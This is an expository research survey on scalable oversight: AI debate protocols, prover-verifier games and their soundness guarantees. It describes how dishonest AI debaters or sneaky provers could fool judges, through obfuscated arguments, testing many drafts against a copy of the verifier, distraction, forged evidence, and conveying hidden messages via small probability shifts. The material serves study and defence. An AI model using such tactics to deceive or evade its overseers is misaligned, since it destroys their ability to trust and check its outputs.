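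Some misleading arguments contain no false step. Irving and colleagues discuss the example of a simulation that involves chance. Suppose Alice wants to show that a healthy company will go bankrupt, so she simulates 100 days of trading and gives each one mildly bad luck. Each day is plausible, but if bad luck has a probability of one-half, the chance of 100 such days in a row is less than 1 in 10^30. Bob can't point to a false day. He could count the bad days in this case, but Irving and colleagues don't believe that a measure that exposes the bias always exists.

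### Why cheap fabrication makes this worse

Barnes and Christiano also describe how a liar can make a flaw as hard to find as they want. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false. The liar then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which.

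If the honest debater disputes "A", the liar picks another uncertain statement, B, and makes two claims. The first is "if B, then A", and the second is "if the first claim is true, then A". Both claims are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. The liar can defend "if A, then F" in the same way, and can continue for any number of rounds.

| Rounds | Claims the liar has to write | Places where the flaw could be |
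|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 60 | about 1 billion |

The dishonest debater writes only two claims per round, because the debate follows a single branch, but each round doubles the number of places where the flaw could be. In a debate held in ordinary language, this strategy requires sub-claims that would probably be true if the answer were right, would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, and sound like something an honest debater would say. A person would need time and some expertise to think of these, but a capable model could produce them in seconds.

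When drafts take little compute to produce, the liar also has more of them to choose from. Suppose an honest debater can find the flaw in 99% of false arguments. A liar who can write only one argument will usually lose. But a liar who can write 500 and test them on a copy of the opponent can present one in which the copy found no flaw. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The argument that reaches the judge may therefore be hard to refute even if a typical false argument is easy to refute. Training can have a similar effect even if the model never tests its drafts, because it reinforces the arguments that win.

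The number of false arguments matters less if the judge follows the rules that Irving and colleagues propose. In competitive debating, a side loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Under the proposed rules, the honest debater only has to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, so a liar who makes 50 bad arguments gives the honest debater 50 chances to win. Irving and colleagues recognise that this rule is awkward when a case combines many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest making debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

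### When the judge sees only part of the evidence

An honest debater can also run out of turns, as in the earlier example of the machine with too many working parts to list. Kovařík and Carey showed that an opponent can cause this deliberately by presenting distracting evidence.

For example, suppose each side has ten turns, and the honest debater needs six of them to show that a drug is safe. The opponent points out that a patient died during the trial. The patient died in a car crash, but the honest debater has to use a turn to explain that. Five such distractions would leave the honest debater one turn short. If each took three turns to explain, two distractions would be enough.

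No one has lied in this example, so making it harder to lie wouldn't help. If the judge couldn't test claims about individual facts, the dishonest debater could also invent a new incident every turn.

In other debates, the judge's opinion may keep changing until the last turn. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be off. Each time a debater reveals another switch that is on, the judge confidently changes sides. Irving and colleagues note that researchers can detect this problem by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement.

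Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other. The judge can then add up the strength of the evidence, and each debater does best to present their strongest points. If they start with the strongest, the judge can stop early. For example, a debater who is 5 units behind with three turns left, and whose last point was worth 1 unit, can't catch up, because the remaining points can add at most 3 units.

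Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't falsify. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When the debaters chose the pixels, lying was harder if the liar had to name a digit in advance. The honest debater then won 88.9% of the time, compared with 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit.

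The rules of a debate can prevent the honest debater from refuting a lie. The dishonest debater found it particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8. The honest debater could have disproved this by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have a line, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit.

### The honest side has cheap labour too

The best reply to these objections is that AI also makes the honest debater's work easier. If the liar can generate thousands of drafts, the honest debater can have thousands of copies check the chosen draft for mistakes. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a much stronger debater might tell lies its opponent can't refute, so they propose using the same model for both sides. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its statements.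 Seeing these would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

The reply works when the liar has to write out the whole argument in steps that are easy to check. The honest debater's copies can then check every step, even in a million-step argument, with about as much work as the liar spent writing it. Barnes and Christiano agree that this approach works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

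Equal resources are not enough for the honest debater when the liar writes only the branch under dispute. With the recipe above, an honest debater with a thousand times as much computing power could search an argument about ten rounds deeper, but the liar could cancel that advantage by writing 20 more claims.

Many disputes may be easier than this. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one of the authors considers requests to find the best option. A debater may offer the best one found so far while knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. An opponent with more computing power can usually win by finding it, so a designer could give each side more computing power in turn and see whether the verdict changes. Factoring is different because a search may produce nothing useful until it finds a factor. Another commenter suggests that it may often be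 difficult to spread a flaw evenly over many steps outside such special cases.

Even with equal computing power, the honest debater may have a harder task. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often have good reason, from long experience, to be confident in a conclusion, but can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An honest AI may likewise have to translate what it has learned from data into steps a judge can follow, while a liar can choose an argument purely for how convincing it looks.

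Later protocols restrict which arguments count, to try to ensure that the honest debater has enough resources to win. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest debater can win within a fixed computing budget. In the one from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the honest debater can defeat a false argument with effort comparable to the dishonest debater's.

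## Debate rules that limit the honest side's work

### Writing out the whole argument

In an obfuscated argument, the flaw is in branches that the dishonest debater never has to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, prevents this by requiring the whole argument in writing.

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
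2. Bob either accepts the argument or points to one step.
3. The judge checks only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong. Alice wins if it is right, or if Bob accepted the argument.

If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work, and the judge makes a fixed number of judgments however large T is. The rules are complete (a correct claim can always win) and sound (a false claim loses to an honest opponent). Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, so they don't depend on how much work it takes to fabricate evidence. For example, a developer training a model to draft long contracts would need people to read only a few disputed sentences of each one.

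People often disagree about whether a step is right, so a second version of the rules allows for varying judgments. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, following a plan that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, she states the probability that a human rater would see such a flaw, say 3/4. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob doesn't dispute it, a random draw excludes the study with probability 3/4, and the review continues. Both debaters contribute to the random draw, so Alice can't choose a series of convenient results, as she did in the earlier example by simulating 100 unlucky days of trading.

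Small errors in many probabilities can add up to a large error in the conclusion. K limits how much the conclusion magnifies such errors. If K is 1, shifting the raters' probabilities by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most one point. The number of ratings needed therefore grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the published rules require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because they allow Alice's figure to differ from the raters' by only 1/600. A practical version would need a much looser tolerance.

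The drawback is that Alice has to write down every step in a form that a patient enough person could check. For example, an AI that proposed a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a calculation with about a million simple steps, each combining two bits into one. She writes down the result of every step, and Bob names a step she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for the number of that step, because 2^20 is about a million, and three more for its result and two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a calculation with s steps.

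There is a proof that, for every question debate can efficiently settle in principle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has at most 2^ℓ different places to look. Since the judge must be able to look at any of the n bits, ℓ has to be at least log₂(n).

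Like the PSPACE theorem, this result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it limits the judge's work but not the honest debater's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how many judgments a debate needs when its steps depend on human values instead of logic.

### Letting the honest debater be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to debates that follow a single branch, but Bob now only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of locating the flaw.

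1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates their probabilities.
3. Alice chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim.
4. At the bottom, the human judge decides whether the last sub-claim is true. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

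Alice's reward depends only on how likely Bob considers her original answer and on whether she correctly predicts how his estimates in one round will contradict those in the round before.

Suppose Alice defends the earlier false claim that N is prime by splitting the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says 90% is too low for one of the claims, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. She does no better by saying it is too high. To gain on average, she would have to know where the factor is.

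The soundness theorem extends this to other false arguments. For every strategy Alice could adopt, there is an honest Bob who prevents her from gaining much by lying. The proof constructs this Bob by starting with one who considers all answers equally likely, then repeatedly correcting errors that Alice could exploit. Bob needs only a limited number of corrections. But nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, because it requires the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find a suitable Bob.

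The theorem's limit on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 99. The guarantee is therefore useful only when Alice breaks questions into very few sub-claims.

Suppose instead that Alice is honest, and that her conclusion requires ten sub-claims to be true, which they all are. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, the same estimates the honest Bob gave in the factoring example. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks, she can show only that Bob was off by ten percentage points, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion.

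The completeness theorem therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument with ten necessary sub-claims has ρ = 10. If the conclusion instead depends on whether most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is about 4. The original paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it by using the overall probability of each sub-claim.

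Soundness doesn't require stability, so the rules err on the side of rejecting claims, and a true claim with no stable argument may lose. This is a serious restriction in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. The paper suggests asking debaters for computer-checked proofs of mathematical sub-claims and using prover-estimator debate for less precise ones.

The guarantee covers only Alice's average result over many questions. It also assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice.

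### Random checks on arguments that can survive errors

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove both of these limits by replacing Bob's estimates with random checks.

1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule that everyone accepts in advance must lead from these answers to her conclusion.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. If it is too easy, Alice loses immediately.
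3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d rounds, the human judge checks the last sub-claim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

Suppose the debaters agree to accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of them, or 66, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers are bad, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have a chance of at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4, of picking one she lied about.

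| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Lies she needs if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, Bob might have to check all 50 to find the lie. The second rule lets him reject such an argument outright. So even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim, an honest Alice loses unless she can find a sturdier argument.

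Li and colleagues measure how easily errors can overturn a conclusion with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A block is any set of sub-claims that would change the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were reversed. Give each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total,

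t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

In the example, every block includes at least 17 of the 66 papers, so giving each paper a weight of 1/17 is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, each sub-claim is a block by itself and needs a weight of 1, for a total of 99. This total is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate, so both sets of rules cover the same arguments.

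Bob also picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the sub-claims she answered wrongly must form a block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1. If the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, Bob picks one that Alice answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

If a paper is too complicated for the judge to assess, Alice may have to break the claim about it into further sub-claims. Suppose there are five levels, with 99 sub-claims at each step and a limit of ρ = 4. Bob's random choices lead to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times gives him a 99% chance of catching a lie. Checking everything would mean examining 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. Under the rules of doubly-efficient debate,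 the judge could check a single claim, but the debaters would still have to work through all 9.5 billion.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this debate, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. If a claim is true and Alice has a sufficiently stable argument, she wins every time by answering truthfully, because every sub-claim Bob could pick will pass the judge's check. If the claim is false, Bob's random checks work equally well against every lie, so he doesn't have to adapt to her strategy. The guarantee also applies to each question separately. Honesty may still be hard to learn, because a lying Alice can win up to 1,023 of every 1,024 debates with five levels. A developer would need thousands of debates on a question to see much difference between her results and an honest debater's.

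Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better for the same arguments. Suppose a checker can see the whole tree of sub-claims, has an honest Bob to help and can question Alice freely. If the tree has d levels and the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments. With ρ = 4, five levels and 99% accuracy, the minimum is 1,004 judgments. This includes judgments Bob makes himself by predicting what a person would say.

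The reason is that a checker who makes fewer judgments will probably miss some set of claims at the bottom that could reverse the conclusion. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different and that debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for or predicting individual answers. Better rules would have to use some other knowledge of how people judge. Until someone finds them, arguments that depend on every detail will still take a lot of work to check unless the debaters write them out in full.

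Bob's part in the example is so mechanical that the judge could pick a paper without him. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) extend this idea to checks on a single AI with no opponent. If a conclusion would survive errors in a share ε of the human judgments behind it, the judge needs a number of spot checks roughly proportional to 1/ε. These checks don't assume that two debaters are equally capable or that one of them is honest. However, they require a calculation specified in advance, while Li and colleagues let Alice choose her sub-claims as she goes. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that no single-AI method of this kind works for every calculation. An opponent is most valuable when one hidden error could overturn the conclusion, because random checks would probably miss it.

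### When someone has fabricated the papers

These guarantees hold whatever message Alice sends, however easy it is to produce. But they depend on the human judgment being right. In the example, the judge has to decide whether a paper is correct and supports the claim. A quick search will expose a paper that doesn't exist, but not a published paper whose author invented the data.

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a share e of the sub-claims at random. An honest Alice then loses a share e of debates, and a dishonest Alice loses at least e + (1 − 2e)/ρ^d. The table gives the results for ρ = 4.

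| Judge's error rate | Honest Alice loses | Dishonest Alice loses at least, one level | Dishonest Alice loses at least, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1% | 25.5% | 1.10% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 10.08% |

With one level, a liar is still detectable when the judge makes errors. With five levels, a judge error rate of 1% is ten times the probability that a debate reaches a lie. An honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates, so a loss would no longer prove that she lied. It would take roughly 250,000 debates to distinguish a liar's loss rate of 1.10% from an honest debater's 1%, and the judge would have to know the error rate very precisely.

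Redundancy can solve this problem if the errors are independent. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people each err independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.001% of the time.

But a good forgery may fool all five. Suppose 49 of the 99 papers really support the claim, and 17 of the others are forgeries that no rater can detect. Alice can list all 66, and Bob's checks will never catch her, even though the raters are right about 82 of the 99 papers. If they could detect eight of the forgeries, each check would have an 8/66 (about 12%) chance of exposing her.

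With five levels, a much smaller share of errors is enough to make a false claim appear true. Errors have to reverse 17 of the claim's 99 sub-claims, each of those reversals requires errors in 17 sub-claims one level down, and so on. At the bottom level, this requires errors in 17^5, or about 1.4 million, of the 9.5 billion claims. A judge who is wrong about only 0.015% of the bottom-level claims can therefore accept the false claim every time, if the errors are in the right places. The limit on sensitivity provides some protection, because without it Alice could claim a majority of 50 to 49 at every level, and a single error at the bottom would be enough.

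A forger can also change the vote by adding papers. If 40 of 99 genuine papers support a claim, adding 78 undetected forgeries that support it would raise its share to 118 of 177, exactly two-thirds. Forgery on that scale is practical when papers are easy to fabricate.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers to a small share of questions. Alice could then win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob changes. It is hard to decide which set of questions the share should be measured over. People may be wrong about very few of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer them towards unusual questions that they tend to get wrong.

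A commenter raised the opposite problem, that Bob could defeat an honest Alice by overwriting every answer relevant to a dispute, since those may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. Someone replied that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison.

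This problem can also arise without deliberate forgery. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research on making AI safe includes many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They say debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence. For example, if 30 of Alice's 66 papers rely on the same fabricated dataset, a majority vote counts that dataset 30 times. The forger then has to deceive the judge about one dataset instead of 17 separate studies.

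### Winning honestly while conveying something else

Even when a reliable judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can influence what the judge believes about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. Suppose the bridge has a rusted bolt and a crack from an earthquake. Either would show that the bridge is unsafe, but the bolt also points to poor maintenance. The opponent gains nothing by disputing the cause, because nobody has asked about it.

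Holland and colleagues prove that the rules of doubly-efficient debate allow a similar strategy. In the version with varying human judgments, Alice states a probability at each step, and the rules tolerate small errors, so she can shift all her probabilities slightly upwards to convey one message and slightly downwards to convey another. If the shift Δ is below a certain limit, her chance of winning changes by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the information the shifts convey about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the whole message has been conveyed.

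With K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that limit, Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, so the proof guarantees a substantial leak only in extremely long debates. Choosing between two true statements, such as the bolt and the crack, could leak as much in a single step.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error in Alice's last W probabilities as well as individual errors. Because random errors tend to cancel out in an average while a persistent shift remains, with W = 100 Bob can detect a shift about ten times smaller than he could in a single step. Under these rules, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose probabilities have a detectable persistent shift wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the average, and the remedy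 doesn't stop Alice from mentioning the rusted bolt instead of the crack.

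## Prover-verifier games and checkers trained against forgers

All the debate rules described so far need a judge who can settle the final sub-claim. Prover-verifier games aim to produce a better judge by training a weaker AI model to recognise wrong answers that a stronger model has tried to make convincing. After training, the weaker model judges solutions without an opponent to point out flaws.

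### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends a message, and the verifier then gives a probability p for each answer. The verifier's loss is −log p(correct answer), while the prover's loss is −log p("yes"), whichever answer is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

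In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but it could inspect only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign. If the image had no plus sign of that colour, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier inspected that patch and output "no".

Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept improving the prover's messages. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with an always-cooperative prover rejected none. They caution that the verifier may still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

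### Why the verifier has to commit first

The result depends on who chooses a strategy first and on when the players see the question. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the question before choosing its rule | It can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right, without checking anything |
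| The prover chooses first | The prover's messages reveal nothing |
| Both choose at once, then see the question | Reliable checking is stable, but so is ignoring the prover |
| The verifier chooses its rule first and sees the question later | Every equilibrium has reliable checking |

Suppose the answer is "yes" to half the questions and the prover chooses first. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier assigns "yes" a probability of zero half the time, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than assign it 50%, and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The prover therefore reveals nothing, as in a pooling equilibrium.

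Now suppose the verifier chooses its strategy first, and the question is whether a number has a factor other than 1 and itself. The verifier does better to accept only a factor that it can confirm by division, because if it accepted any confident argument, the prover would supply one for every number. For 8,633, the prover can send 89, since 89 × 97 = 8,633, but for 8,641, which is prime, the prover has no such factor to send and the verifier will reject any message.

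### Soundness covers every possible message

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the game to language models at OpenAI. A helpful prover h tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that it accepts. Let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier fully accepts solution z to problem x, and 0 if it fully rejects it. The ideal game has two properties:

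- **Completeness:** for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every incorrect solution z, v(x, z) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first and the provers can send any message, these properties hold exactly when the players are in equilibrium. If the verifier gave any credit to an incorrect solution, the sneaky prover could gain by sending it.

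Soundness applies to every incorrect solution, however little work it took to write, so the ideal equilibrium holds even if fabrication takes no effort. The third premise of the argument from cheap fabrication, that such protocols depend on lying being difficult, is therefore false for this ideal game, as it is for computer-checked proofs.

However, the proof assumes that the verifier has some rule available that separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a small model may have no such rule for a difficult question. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for a verifier that rejects most incorrect solutions from provers in the same model family as the helpful prover.

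### Training on grade-school mathematics

The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and math problems with known answers. One model played both provers, and the prompt specified its role. Each round had two steps.

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against this verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles.

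Both models started each round from their original state, so only the verifier's training examples changed from one round to the next.

For each problem, the prover wrote several solutions. Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of the group. In the most successful version, the reward was

V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suited the role,
−V′ if V′ > 0 and it did not, and
−1 if V′ ≤ 0.

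For example, an incorrect solution that scored 2 points above average gave the sneaky prover a reward of 2 and the helpful prover a reward of -2. Another version followed the theory more closely by putting correctness before persuasiveness, but it worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking for mistakes.

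The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. They need three gallons, because 1,150 / 400 = 2.875, so each should pay $75. The sneaky prover's only error was to write that 1,150 / 400 was 3.25, which it rounded up to four gallons, making each share $100.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards and counted the training steps each needed to find a reliable way to fool the verifier. This count directly measures how hard it is to fabricate convincing evidence, and it generally rose from round to round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no new prover succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the first. When it had a thousandth, provers trained with two of the three rewards still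 succeeded until the final rounds. But once a prover has learned a trick, each further forgery takes almost no effort.

### Can people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues also gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer became harder to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, even though the helpful prover solved far more problems.

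The training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving. In an earlier pilot with ten people, participants judged its solutions less accurately as the rounds went on. The pilot is weak evidence, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or more practised. If the effect is real, training a prover to fool a small model also makes its forgeries harder for people to spot.

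The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the other. To avoid this loss, they split the prover's job between a solver, which trains only to find the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so the verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one.

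The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single prover trained in the usual way answered 22.3% correctly. Splitting the job may not explain all of this gap, because the single prover had no opportunity to reason before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee note. They used small, old models (Llama-2-7b as the solver and translator, Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier) and did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

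A faithful translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, so 43% of the translator's solutions supported wrong answers. During training, Kim and Lee penalised the translator when such a solution convinced the verifier, which they could do only because they knew the correct answers.

### Searching for the verifier's mistakes

Unlike the ideal verifier, a trained one has an error rate. Suppose each forgery has a chance ε of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N forgeries passes is

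1 − (1 − ε)^N.

When ε is 1% and N is 500, this is about 0.993, as in the earlier example of a liar with 500 drafts.

| Chance that one forgery passes | At least one of 500 passes | At least one of 1 million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.05% | 63% |

If a forger makes N attempts, the verifier needs an error rate of about 0.05/N per attempt to hold the chance of accepting at least one forgery to 5%. If forgeries become easier to make and forgers submit a thousand times as many, the error rate has to fall by a factor of a thousand. Even then, a forger that trains against the verifier can have more than a 5% chance, because it learns from each failure instead of guessing at random.

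Limiting attempts helps only if the limit covers the forger's private tests. A forger that can submit only one solution and can't predict the verdict succeeds 1% of the time, but a forger with a copy of the verifier can test 500 drafts in private and submit one that passes. Testing against a model similar to the verifier might be enough. Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and they suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself.

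Forgeries are also unlikely to pass or fail independently of one another. A verifier that accepts 1% of forgeries on average might be slightly unreliable on every question or completely unreliable on a few.

| Where the verifier makes its mistakes | Chance that at least one of 500 forgeries passes on a random question |
|---|---|
| 1% of forgeries pass on every question | 99.3% |
| 2% pass on half of the questions, none on the rest | 50% |
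| All pass on 1% of questions, none on the rest | 1% |

In the last case, making more attempts on the same question doesn't help the forger, but a forger who can choose the question, or steer a conversation towards it, succeeds every time. As with human raters, adding a second verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

Forgeries that are easy to produce can also overwhelm a verifier without any search. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 1% of forgeries. Given 100 of each, it accepts 90 correct solutions and 1 forgery, so almost everything it accepts is correct. If there are 10,000 forgeries instead, it accepts 100 forgeries, and more than half of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

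### Learning from each forgery

Retraining a verifier can limit the total number of successful forgeries, however many the forger tries. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that checks reasoning step by step and, after each verdict, learns where the first mistake was. The prover can adapt to the verifier.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules for recognising a valid step, and one of them is right. The verifier can follow the majority of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. Each time it is wrong, it eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most nine mistakes, however many solutions a forger submits.

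A verifier that must never accept an invalid step can accept a step only if all the remaining rules accept it. A wrong rejection may eliminate just one rule, so the verifier could reject valid steps 999 times before it finds the right rule. Balcan and colleagues work out the best compromises between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. In some cases, allowing one more wrong acceptance prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

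These limits hold only if the right rule is among the candidates and someone discovers every mistake. If a forgery passes and nobody notices, the verifier learns nothing from it. When only the AI can answer a question, an overseer may never discover the forgery.

### Checks that the forger cannot predict

A verifier can also frustrate a forger's search by choosing its checks at random after the forger has submitted its work. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser picks one at random and checks it against the records. A schedule with a conflict fails this check at least 1% of the time, whatever the AI says. Repetition now helps the verifier, by the same arithmetic as for the forger's 500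 drafts, and after 299 random checks the schedule has less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

If the organiser carries out only 90% of checks correctly, the number of checks needed rises to 332. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers only one review of one claim. If an AI submitted 20 new schedules with conflicts, and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

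Cryptographers deal with repeated attempts by making the error rate extremely small. *Sable* (2026) describes a system for proving that an output came from the stated language model. The random checks come from a public mathematical function, so a forger can test attempts in private. After Q attempts, the forger's chance of having succeeded is at most about Q × 2^(−103.4). Even with a billion billion attempts, that chance is less than one in ten trillion.

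Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, try to get neural networks to learn proof systems with random questions. They use the standard definition of soundness with errors, which requires the verifier to accept a correct claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c and to accept a false one with probability at most ε_s whatever the prover does, where ε_c + ε_s < 1. They show that the equivalence Anil and colleagues proved between equilibrium and reliable checking can fail when the verifier can make such errors.

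The original game scores the verifier on its average loss, which can be low even if the verifier is wrong about every question in a rare category. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the equivalence by scoring the verifier on its worst error on correct claims plus its worst error on false ones. This method requires finding those worst errors. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which trains a classifier against a helpful and an adversarial prover and lets the classifier answer "don't know", notes that an exhaustive search for the best adversary isn't feasible for complex data.

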